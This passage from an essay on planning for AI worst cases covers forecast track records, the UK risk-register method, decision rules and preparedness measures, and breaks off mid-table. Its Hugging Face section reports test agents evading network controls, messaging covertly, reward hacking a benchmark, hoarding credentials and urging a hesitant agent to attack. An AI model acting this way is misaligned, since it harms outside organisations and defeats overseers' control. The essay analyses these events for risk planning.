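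Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter rule about dates in a project that analysed 300 forecasts. A forecast counted as a success only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For example, a device predicted in 1990 to appear in 2010 had to appear between 2004 and 2016. About 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all.

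*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most encouraging result. Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. A forecast counted as fully correct if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if only in experimental use, and partly correct forecasts earned partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

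Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30 percent rule again, to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, this time including forecasts about population and the economy. Her team could establish what had happened for 435 of the 761 usable forecasts.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | A panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
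| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Right year, within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | A working system existed in time, with partial credit | 76% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, at least ten years ahead | Right year, within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent comes from the scoring rules. If someone in 1990 expected a device by 2010 and it arrived in 2000, the forecast would fail under Fye and colleagues' rule and pass under Kott and Perconti's. Neither rule is ideal for a worst-case analyst. A danger that arrives ten years early is a serious failure of foresight, but Kott and Perconti's rule counts the forecast as correct. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain statement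 that the technology would exist.

The studies disagree about whether forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Mullins found success rates of 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond 20 years. Her finding that trend analysis beat expert opinion, by 48 percent to 16 percent, is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. That study predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although armies had been using bazookas since 1942.

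Forecasts about computing did comparatively well in all three technology studies. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for information technologies, such as sensors and communications, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. This is compatible with Farmer and Lafond's finding that fast-improving technologies are less predictable, because the two results measure different errors. If a cost forecast is wrong by a factor of four and the cost halves every year, the technology reaches the expected cost only two years early or late. If the cost falls by 3 percent a year, the same error amounts to about 45 years. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right about when an AI capability will arrive and still be badly wrong about how capable AI will be in a given year.

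All four studies start from forecasts that somebody made, so they leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call failing to predict a technology just as serious as making a false prediction. For worst cases it can be more serious, since a country can't prepare for a weapon it hasn't thought of. The scores also mostly concern whether a technology would exist, so they offer little evidence about whether people can predict the harm it will do.

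### How forecasts about AI have done

Nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, because no such forecast has been settled in a way that everyone accepts. Older predictions give little reason for confidence. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Survey results have also been unstable. In one survey, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year.

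Shorter forecasts are easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of their scenario with events. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If progress that took four months in the scenario actually took eight, the pace was 50 percent. The average across categories was roughly 65 percent.

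*AI 2027* overestimated some developments and underestimated others. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario put the leading AI company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead at two months at most. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice.

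The forecasters graded their own work, and the 65 percent figure depends on several of their choices. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75 percent, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. Progress on time horizons was at 104 percent of the pace in a central version of their 2025 model, but 66 percent of the pace in the graph they published, which contained an error. At 65 percent of the original pace, the story's rapid advance from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff.

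*AI 2027* was written by people who expected unusually fast progress. Forecasters with more ordinary expectations have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked superforecasters and specialists how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said about 2 percent and specialists about 9 percent, and AI systems did it in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. That inference relies on benchmarks and shares their weaknesses, but it agrees with the worm survey, where both groups gave dates that now look late.

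Forecasters can overestimate progress on one measure and underestimate it on another, so correcting all their forecasts in the same direction can make some of them worse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for that year. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the survey's respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by December, when the actual score was 81, but predicted only about half the actual combined revenue of the leading AI companies.

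Grades also depend on what the grader looks for. Narayanan and Kapoor consider Kokotajlo's 2021 essay accurate about technology and mostly wrong about society. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one of his co-authors calls it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Published scoring rules make such differences easier to see. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions, 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. It rates three of eight major predictions as on track and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to grade.

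### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their developer's controls and attacked an outside company without being told to, a scenario that critics had for years been able to call hypothetical. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and found ways to exchange messages, although most were meant to work alone. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

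METR investigated independently and estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA é próximo* (2026). Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because they believed the scoring program would also check how they got the answer. The program didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

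#### What earlier warnings had foreseen

Researchers had described this kind of cheating, which they call reward hacking, a decade earlier. In a well-known demonstration, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. The agents in July also tried to earn a score by the wrong means, but they were capable enough to break into other people's computers to do so.

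Some agents went further and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, even when this did not help with their own tasks. Theorists had long warned that AI systems might seek resources and access as a means to almost any goal. The July agents' behaviour is evidence for that argument, but they had been given tasks about breaking into software, so it is less surprising than it would be in a translation system, for example.

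Forecasters were less sure when AI would be able to hack on its own. *AI 2027* predicted that training in programming and web browsing would also make a model a good hacker. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that prediction in February 2026, they thought AI was already strong at helping human hackers but found it unclear how well it could hack alone. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in 2025, no model completed an attack on a simulated company network without hints, but within a year agents had attacked two real companies.

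The general warnings did not specify which signs OpenAI's staff should look for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. One internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand how significant this was. Their repairs happened to delete the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and the agents found another way to communicate. OpenAI thinks this behaviour may have spread from training in which it deliberately taught agents to work together. The agents also took on one another's goals. When one stopped because it judged an action against Hugging Face unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

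#### How far the harm went

The agents gained far more access than they used. OpenAI says they obtained administrator-level control over several of Hugging Face's server clusters, along with passwords for its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. The company's later investigation found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The damage was therefore limited in large part because the agents weren't pursuing a destructive goal. Somebody who deliberately gave similar agents such a goal could have caused much more damage.

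The incident makes it more likely that AI agents can leave a test environment, work together and attack outsiders without a human directing them, which is one step in many worst-case scenarios. It is much weaker evidence about later steps, such as whether agents could survive a determined attempt to stop them. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on the day its security alert led it to investigate. The outside evidence also has gaps. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Some activity had left no record, and the investigators used AI agents to help them read the records that did exist.

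Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "near zero". Exame rightly calls this a personal judgement and points out that the incident can't be used to estimate the rate of future catastrophes. Counting smaller failures could eventually help show how often those happen. California sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and a loss of control does not necessarily involve a successful attack. Even a confirmed count would not show how often such failures happen without the number of test runs.

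OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and tightened its safeguards, so this warning may also change the risk it revealed. California alleges that another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. In July, ten days passed between the agents' first search for answers on outside systems and the alert that exposed them. In September, according to the complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. If that account is right, the company had become much faster at detecting an escape but still could not reliably prevent one or stop it automatically.

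## How bad a case should be planned for?

Nobody can tell from the July break-in how much harm AI agents will do next time, but governments and companies still have to decide what to prepare for. A bad year will overwhelm them if they prepare only for an average one, but preparing for the worst thing anyone can imagine will leave little money for anything else. Emergency planners have a practical way to choose a level in between. Decision theorists have several rules for the same choice, which can give different answers even from the same figures.

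### The reasonable worst case

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it. The latest public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the pandemic scenario assumes half the population falls ill. The river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

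The department that handles a subject day to day is responsible for the risk. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the department estimates the likelihood and impact, and officials consult experts on the scenario. Expert panels, each with an independent chair, then review the result. The panels include people from industry, charities, universities and local services, partly to avoid groupthink.

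Officials score each scenario's likelihood from 1 to 5. For accidents and natural hazards, the score represents the chance that the scenario will occur within five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, they use a two-year period because these threats change faster. The same score therefore means a higher yearly rate for an attack than for an accident. The last two columns below convert the probability bands into average intervals between events, assuming a constant rate.

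| Score | Chance within the window | Average interval, accidents and natural hazards | Average interval, malicious risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Over 2,500 years | Over 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 500–2,500 years | 200–1,000 years |
| 3 | 1–5% | 100–500 years | 40–200 years |
| 4 | 5–25% | 17–100 years | 7–40 years |
| 5 | Above 25% | Under 17 years | Under 7 years |

The impact score also runs from 1 to 5, from minor to catastrophic. Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic losses, environmental damage and disruption of essential services, and base the score on the most severe. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A national power cut also scores 5 for impact but is less likely.

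According to an older official note on the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials could leave out a risk that was too mild to challenge central government, too similar to a more likely risk, too narrowly described, or impossible to assess for lack of evidence. They could also leave out a scenario with less than a one in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next one to two years.

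Planning only for disasters above a certain likelihood can exclude most of the expected harm. Suppose one disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people, while another has a one in 200,000 chance and would kill 60 million. The expected number of deaths is 10 for the first and 300 for the second, but the limit excludes the second because it is so unlikely. Excluding it still makes sense for people who plan hospital beds and emergency shelters, since neither would help much if nearly everyone in the country died, but it makes less sense for people deciding whether to prevent the disaster.

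### Why AI fits the method badly

The UK government separates acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which do gradual damage over many years. It treats AI as a chronic risk, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance. A separate assessment, the *Chronic risks analysis* of July 2025, covers 26 such risks. Departments must also show how chronic risks make their acute risks worse. For example, the government notes that AI can automate cyberattacks and reduce the skill they require.

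In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the government's technology department had a separate AI risk register that included loss of control. He did not give that register's assessment of how likely or harmful loss of control would be. The guide published in July still lists AI as a chronic risk.

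A good argument for this arrangement is that many risks share the same consequences, and the government deliberately prepares for those. A hospital whose computers fail needs the same paper records and backup equipment whether a person or an AI system wrote the attack. But AI can also cause a sudden emergency of its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so within days, and responding required people who knew how to find and stop AI agents.

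Spreading AI's effects across other risks can also hide their total size. Suppose ten kinds of attack each have a 1 percent chance of happening within two years, and AI doubles each chance to 2 percent. All ten stay in the 1 to 5 percent band, so their scores don't change. But if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one rises from about 10 percent to about 18 percent. If one new model made all ten easier at once, several might happen together, and departments that assess their risks separately could easily miss this.

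AI can also change a lot in two years. At the doubling time that AISI estimated in February 2026, time horizons on cyber tasks would grow about 34-fold in that time. A single likelihood for the whole period would therefore hide a large difference between the first month and the last, though attacks wouldn't necessarily become 34 times as likely.

### An Australian attempt

Australia has no national risk assessment, so the charity Good Ancestors used the British method to assess AI risks there. It surveyed 64 experts in fields such as AI, security, law and public policy. They estimated how likely each of five threats was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years and, separately, how severe the harm could be. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) gives the share of experts who chose each answer.

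| Threat | At least a 55% chance of moderate harm | Harm would be "significant" or worse | Government measures are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent does its task badly or invents results | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| An AI agent exceeds its authority or pursues another goal | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Somebody misuses an open-weight model | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| AI gives more people dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
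| An AI system escapes human control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

Moderate harm started at about nine deaths or A$20 million in losses, significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and catastrophic harm at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. The threats experts considered most likely were generally not those they considered most severe. In The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), the researchers put the likelihood of harm at 40 to 50 percent for dangerous capabilities and 10 to 20 percent for loss of control. The median expert thought loss of control would be catastrophic, and the researchers concluded that it was comparable to a pandemic in the British assessment.

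This comparison probably overstates the risk from loss of control. The British register gives the likelihood of a catastrophic pandemic, while the Australian figure is the chance of at least moderate harm, which could mean ten deaths. If that chance is 15 percent and half of these events are catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe is 7.5 percent, which is in the same band as a pandemic. If only one in ten is catastrophic, the chance is 1.5 percent, one band lower. The survey didn't ask experts what share would be catastrophic.

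The median expert rated loss of control catastrophic, but only narrowly, since 54 percent of experts chose that rating. Descriptions of the study also differ on whether some of the figures for deaths and losses are yearly or total, which could make them several times larger or smaller.

The researchers were not neutral. Good Ancestors recommends an Australian AI law and helps to organise a campaign, Australians for AI Safety. The campaign's press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), presents the results as support for such a law. This may have influenced which experts agreed to take part, though it doesn't make their answers wrong. According to the press release, Alexander Saeri contributed to the Australian report. He later led the international survey of 272 experts, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be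 if the researchers were unconnected.

The study shows that analysts can fit AI into the British method if they define specific threats. It is more useful for finding gaps in preparation than for ranking AI against floods and pandemics.

### Preparing for the wrong disaster

Hallett (2024), who chaired Britain's official inquiry into COVID-19, concluded in *Module 1* that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic because it relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. In 2019, many people had thought Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic.

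Before COVID-19, officials had only two reasonable worst-case scenarios for human infectious diseases. One was pandemic influenza, and the other was a new disease that might kill a large share of its victims but would infect relatively few people. SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003, fit the second scenario, with about 8,100 known cases worldwide and a death rate of nearly 10 percent. COVID-19 killed roughly 1 percent of those it infected but eventually reached most of the world. By June 2023, Britain had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving it.

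A plan for severe influenza may not cover even a less severe coronavirus, because the two diseases can call for different responses. Planners had assumed that influenza would spread whatever they did, so they prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead. They had not prepared to test people on a large scale, trace their contacts and isolate those infected. Planning for more influenza deaths would not have corrected this, because those measures were part of a different scenario.

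The inquiry also found that planners gave too little thought to how one problem could cause another, how the response itself could do harm, and who would be especially vulnerable. It found groupthink in the expert advice as well. The government commissioned its first external review of the whole security risk assessment only in January 2021, a year into the pandemic.

A review of the 2009 influenza pandemic warned that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. That pandemic caused 457 officially recorded deaths in Britain, while the 1918–1920 pandemic killed about 228,000 there, roughly 500 times as many. A plan written only for a pandemic like that of 1918 could lead to an excessive response to one like that of 2009.

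The choice of influenza looks worse in hindsight than it was. Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the biggest predictable threat of this kind, and that giving it priority was understandable. Adding scenarios also makes more work for officials, who would have 475 to keep up to date if they wrote five for each of the register's 95 entries. The most useful additions are probably those that require something the existing plans lack, such as a testing system, rather than those that only change the number of deaths slightly.

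The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked the governments of Britain to move away from single worst cases and assess a wider range of cases, along with ways to prevent or limit an emergency. The governments replied in January 2025. By July 2026, the British government had extended its approach to all five routes by which diseases spread and held its largest pandemic exercise. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) is a more detailed assessment of health threats and covers diseases spread by insects, for example, as well as those spread through the air.

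These changes address part of the criticism. Planners now consider more kinds of disease, but the 2026 register and UKHSA's assessment still use one reasonable worst case for each risk. The government has also kept the system in which one department leads on each risk, although Hallett wanted to abolish it for emergencies that affect the whole of society. The Cabinet Office says it has instead strengthened its own leadership in such emergencies.

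A government that planned for only one worst case for AI could repeat the influenza mistake. If it planned only for an AI system escaping from a large company's computers, it might practise shutting down data centres and still be unprepared for thousands of criminals running a free model on their own machines, which could not all be shut down from one place.

### Three rules, three answers

A scenario describes what could happen, but not how much weight the worst outcome should have in a decision. Suppose the city with the AI ambulance system can start using it everywhere now, introduce it one district at a time, or keep its human dispatchers. The system may have a serious hidden flaw. The second and third columns give the lives saved over ten years compared with keeping the dispatchers, and a negative number means extra deaths.

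| Choice | All goes well | All goes badly | Expected value at a 1% chance of the bad outcome | Largest regret | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | 100 | −100 |
| Deploy in stages | 7 | −8 | 6.85 | 8 | −8 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A planner who follows expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Deploying now gives 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9 lives, so the city should deploy now.

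Another rule is to minimize the largest possible regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. If all goes well, holding back has a regret of 10, because the city could have saved ten lives by deploying now. If all goes badly, deploying in stages has a regret of 8 and deploying now has a regret of 100. Deploying in stages has the smallest maximum regret, so a planner who follows this rule chooses it.

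The third rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That means holding back.

Only expected value depends on the probability. If *p* is the chance that all goes badly, deploying now has an expected value of 10 − 110*p*, and deploying in stages has one of 7 − 15*p*. The two are equal when

*p* = 3/95 ≈ 3.2%

Above about 3.2 percent, deploying in stages has the higher expected value. A score of 3 on the government's scale covers 1 to 5 percent, so it would not be enough to decide between the options.

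If the planners can't narrow the range, they have reason to prefer stages, because wrongly choosing stages loses fewer expected lives than wrongly deploying now. Choosing stages saves about two fewer expected lives than deploying now at 1 percent, but 6.5 more at 10 percent. A planner can therefore prefer stages because the 1 percent estimate might be wrong, without adopting a special rule for worst cases.

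Minimising regret leads to the same choice here, but it has the odd weakness that adding an option the planners reject can change their choice. Suppose a neighbouring city already uses the system, and the planners could hold back and also lend their dispatchers to that city. On balance, this would lose five more lives than holding back alone if all goes well, and save five more if all goes badly. The largest regret would then be 13 for deploying in stages, 10 for holding back and 15 for lending the dispatchers, so the planners would switch from stages to holding back.

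Maximin is easier to apply, but it ignores how likely the bad outcome is and how much the city gives up to avoid it. Under maximin, the planners would hold back even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion and deploying now would save 10,000 lives. They would also give up the seven lives that deploying in stages would probably save.

Expected value also helps explain why the worst case worth preparing for can vary with the cost of the precaution. A measure that would prevent a loss entirely is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is higher than the cost divided by the loss. If an outage would cost £50 million, a £1,000 precaution is worthwhile when the chance of an outage is above one in 50,000, while a £5 million precaution needs a chance above one in ten. The city can sensibly take the £1,000 precaution against a very unlikely outage and reject the £5 million one against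 the same outage.

People can also disagree about where to set a threshold. In 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In an interview years later, he said the highest chance he would have accepted was about three in a million. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies the idea of a highest acceptable chance to AI. In the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the limit they would set for pushing to keep America's lead in AI.

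The result shows how many people are uncomfortable with the risk, but without knowing each person's limit, we can't tell how large they think it is. Someone with Compton's limit would answer as the 61 percent did even if they thought the chance of a catastrophe was four in a million.

### Whether holding back is the safe choice

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that doing nothing might also cause serious harm, so a rule against everything that might cause such harm would rule out every option. People who think the rule gives clear advice have usually noticed the dangers of a new technology and overlooked the dangers of living without it.

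Holding back scores zero in the city's table only because the planners measured the other choices against it. Suppose they count all deaths from slow dispatching instead, and expect 20 with human dispatchers in normal conditions. Deploying now would then mean 10 deaths if all goes well and 120 if all goes badly. Suppose also that a severe heatwave could overwhelm the human dispatchers and kill 150 people, most of whom the AI system would have reached. The worst outcome of holding back is now worse than that of deploying now, so a planner who follows maximin would no longer hold back. The decision changes only because the planners have now looked for worst cases of holding back as well as of deploying.

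The same objection applies to laws about AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government, wants AI-specific regulation to be a last resort. An opinion article from the University of Queensland (2026) agrees with the commission that badly designed rules could slow innovation and lose productivity gains, but disputes that regulation should be a last resort. Sunstein adds in *Maximin* that some technologies offer a small chance of enormous benefits, which he calls miracles. If AI might cure a common cancer, a five-year delay could lead to millions of deaths, which would be just as irreversible as deaths in an accident.

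Defenders of precaution can accept all this and still argue, as Taleb and several colleagues did in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, that some losses need different treatment. The paper focuses on ruin, a loss so complete that nobody can recover from it. A 1 percent yearly chance of ruin may look acceptable, but over a century it amounts to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A society that accepts such a risk whenever the expected gain is large enough will probably not survive to enjoy the gains. On this view, strict precaution should apply only to the few losses that could spread everywhere and last forever, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis should apply to the rest.

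Expected value can also fail when there is no clear limit to the possible loss. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of losing £10 billion, a one in 100 chance of losing £100 billion, a one in 1,000 chance of losing £1 trillion, and so on. Each step adds £1 billion to the expected loss, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman made a more general version of this argument about climate change. If the probability of extreme losses falls more slowly than their size grows, the expected loss has no upper limit. In that case, the choice to exclude "highly unlikely extremes" determines the answer.

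Critics reply that losses are limited because there is only a finite amount to lose, and that unlimited possible benefits would cause the same problem in the other direction. Both points are mathematically correct, but they don't help much in practice, because even a finite loss as large as the death of everyone alive can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, has proposed conditions under which maximin is reasonable. Decision makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Sunstein also accepts that the rule can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst case is grave enough, provided that avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much, so the two sides agree more than their slogans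 suggest. The city doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, because the seven lives it could save matter and the worst outcome of deploying in stages, though bad, is limited.

An AI system that might permanently escape human control comes much closer to meeting these conditions. Nobody has a reliable probability, and the loss could be total. The hardest condition to judge is how much people would give up by waiting. If a pause only delayed the benefits, people could end it once they knew more, but they could not undo an extinction. This seems to me the best reason to give the risk of building the system more weight than the benefits lost by waiting. But if one careful developer paused, a careless one might build the system first, and then waiting could also lead to an irreversible loss. Whether that would happen depends on rivals and governments, and no decision rule can settle it.

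Much of the remaining dispute is about who must provide evidence. Neil Thompson, whose MIT group worked on the survey of 272 experts, says in a University of Queensland (2026) news release that nuclear power and aviation would not tolerate risks as high as the experts estimated. Neither industry follows maximin, since reactors run and aircraft fly even though both can kill people. Regulators instead require companies to show that the chance of disaster is low enough. Applying that standard to AI would stop some harmless systems, because developers can't yet produce such evidence. Without that standard, the public bears the risk until somebody shows that a system is dangerous, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible.

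The burden of proof matters most when deployment in stages isn't possible. A company can try a model on a few hundred customers first, but it can't withdraw open weights, so deciding whether to publish them is like choosing between only the first and last rows of the city's table. Between those two, deployment has the higher expected value if the chance of the bad outcome is below about 9 percent. That threshold assumes the loss is ten times the gain, as it is in the table. If the loss from an open-weight model were 1,000 times the gain, the threshold would fall to about 0.1 percent.

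## What can be done about a worst case, and when should it start?

Once planners have chosen how bad a case to prepare for, they can find possible measures by tracing the scenario's chain of causes and looking for points where someone could intervene. When to start each measure depends on how long it takes and how fast the danger grows. An AI capability can double several times before a slow measure is ready.

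### From a chain of causes to a list of measures

Suppose the hospital group with the old software wants to prepare for a computer worm that criminals have built with the help of AI. Its planners write out the steps of the attack and, for each step, ask whether anyone could prevent it, detect it, contain the harm or repair the damage. The times in the table are invented.

| Step in the attack | Possible measure | Effect | Time needed |
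|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws | Test for this skill during training | Detects | 3 months |
| Criminals get the model | Delay publishing its weights | Prevents | 1 month |
| They write a worm that uses a new flaw | Let software makers use the model first to find and fix flaws | Prevents | 4 months |
| The worm enters a hospital | Replace the old software | Prevents | 18 months |
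| It spreads to other hospitals | Divide the network into sections that staff can cut off | Contains | 12 months |
| Doctors lose access to patient records | Keep offline backups and practise working on paper | Repairs | 2 months |

The hospital group can take only the last three measures itself. The others depend on AI developers and software makers, who could protect thousands of organisations at once but may not act in time.

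The planners then check each measure against other scenarios. Offline backups would also help if a state stole a private model, if an AI agent escaped from a test, or if a faulty update brought down the computers. Dividing the network would help against all the attacks but do little about an update that reached every section at once. Delaying the release of a model's weights would help only against people who planned to use that model.

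Measures that help in many scenarios are usually the best place to start, because planners can choose them without knowing which scenario will happen. But a measure that helps in only one scenario may still be badly needed there, as mass testing was for COVID-19. After choosing the widely useful measures, planners should therefore look for any serious scenario that those measures don't address.

Governments can sort their options by how much each depends on when AI transforms the economy. Sarma and colleagues recommend investing in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination, which would be useful whether that happens in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense mainly if it happens early, so they want officials who propose such rules to state that assumption.

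### Gaps in American emergency plans

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses scenarios to look for gaps in the US government's defences. For each of three threats, it describes a plausible scenario and lists ways officials could detect the threat and respond. The threats are an AI system that escapes control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

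In the story about loss of control, an AI system makes a company's research ten times faster. Tests suggest that it can almost deceive the scientists who oversee it and may soon be able to break out of the company's network. The company keeps using the system because it fears being overtaken by a less careful rival. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom in the government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

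This detail suggests an inexpensive measure, a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular interviews with developers' employees, inspectors stationed inside the companies, and response plans that specify the conditions for activating them. They found that the National Preparedness Report, an official review of the country's readiness for emergencies, did not cover risks from AI.

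A hotline helps only if the person who answers understands the report and can act on it. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, one team at OpenAI saw warning signs that some of the company's leaders failed to understand. Wasil and colleagues therefore also recommend regular drills, which can expose such failures before a real emergency.

Some measures have to be in place before an emergency begins. Wasil and colleagues want companies to set up security for a powerful model's weights before they build the model, because the government may be able to do little once somebody has stolen the weights.

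### Testing a plan against many futures

A plan that works in a handful of written scenarios may still fail in others. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a RAND method that tests a plan against hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how well the plan would do under different assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan and test it again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

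RAND used the method with a Southern California water agency whose 25-year plan from 2005 did not account for climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the futures. Three conditions together caused the high costs: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, less water seeping into the ground, and an unexpectedly large effect of climate change on imported water.

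The analysts then let the plan change over time. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with demand and take further action if the gap exceeded a preset threshold. With the same early investments, failures fell to about 30. The agency also chose to expand water recycling and surplus water storage early, which reduced failures to 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ability to adjust the plan later.

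Failure in 120 of 200 futures doesn't mean a 60 percent chance of failure, because nobody knows how likely each future is. The futures also differ only in the factors the analysts thought to vary. And in the model, the agency always acts when the gap reaches the threshold, but a real agency might not.

The hospital group can do a small version of this test by hand. Its planners don't know how fast AI will improve or how capable it must become before attacks on their old software are easy. The table shows how many months they have before AI reaches that level.

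| Dangerous level compared with today's | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
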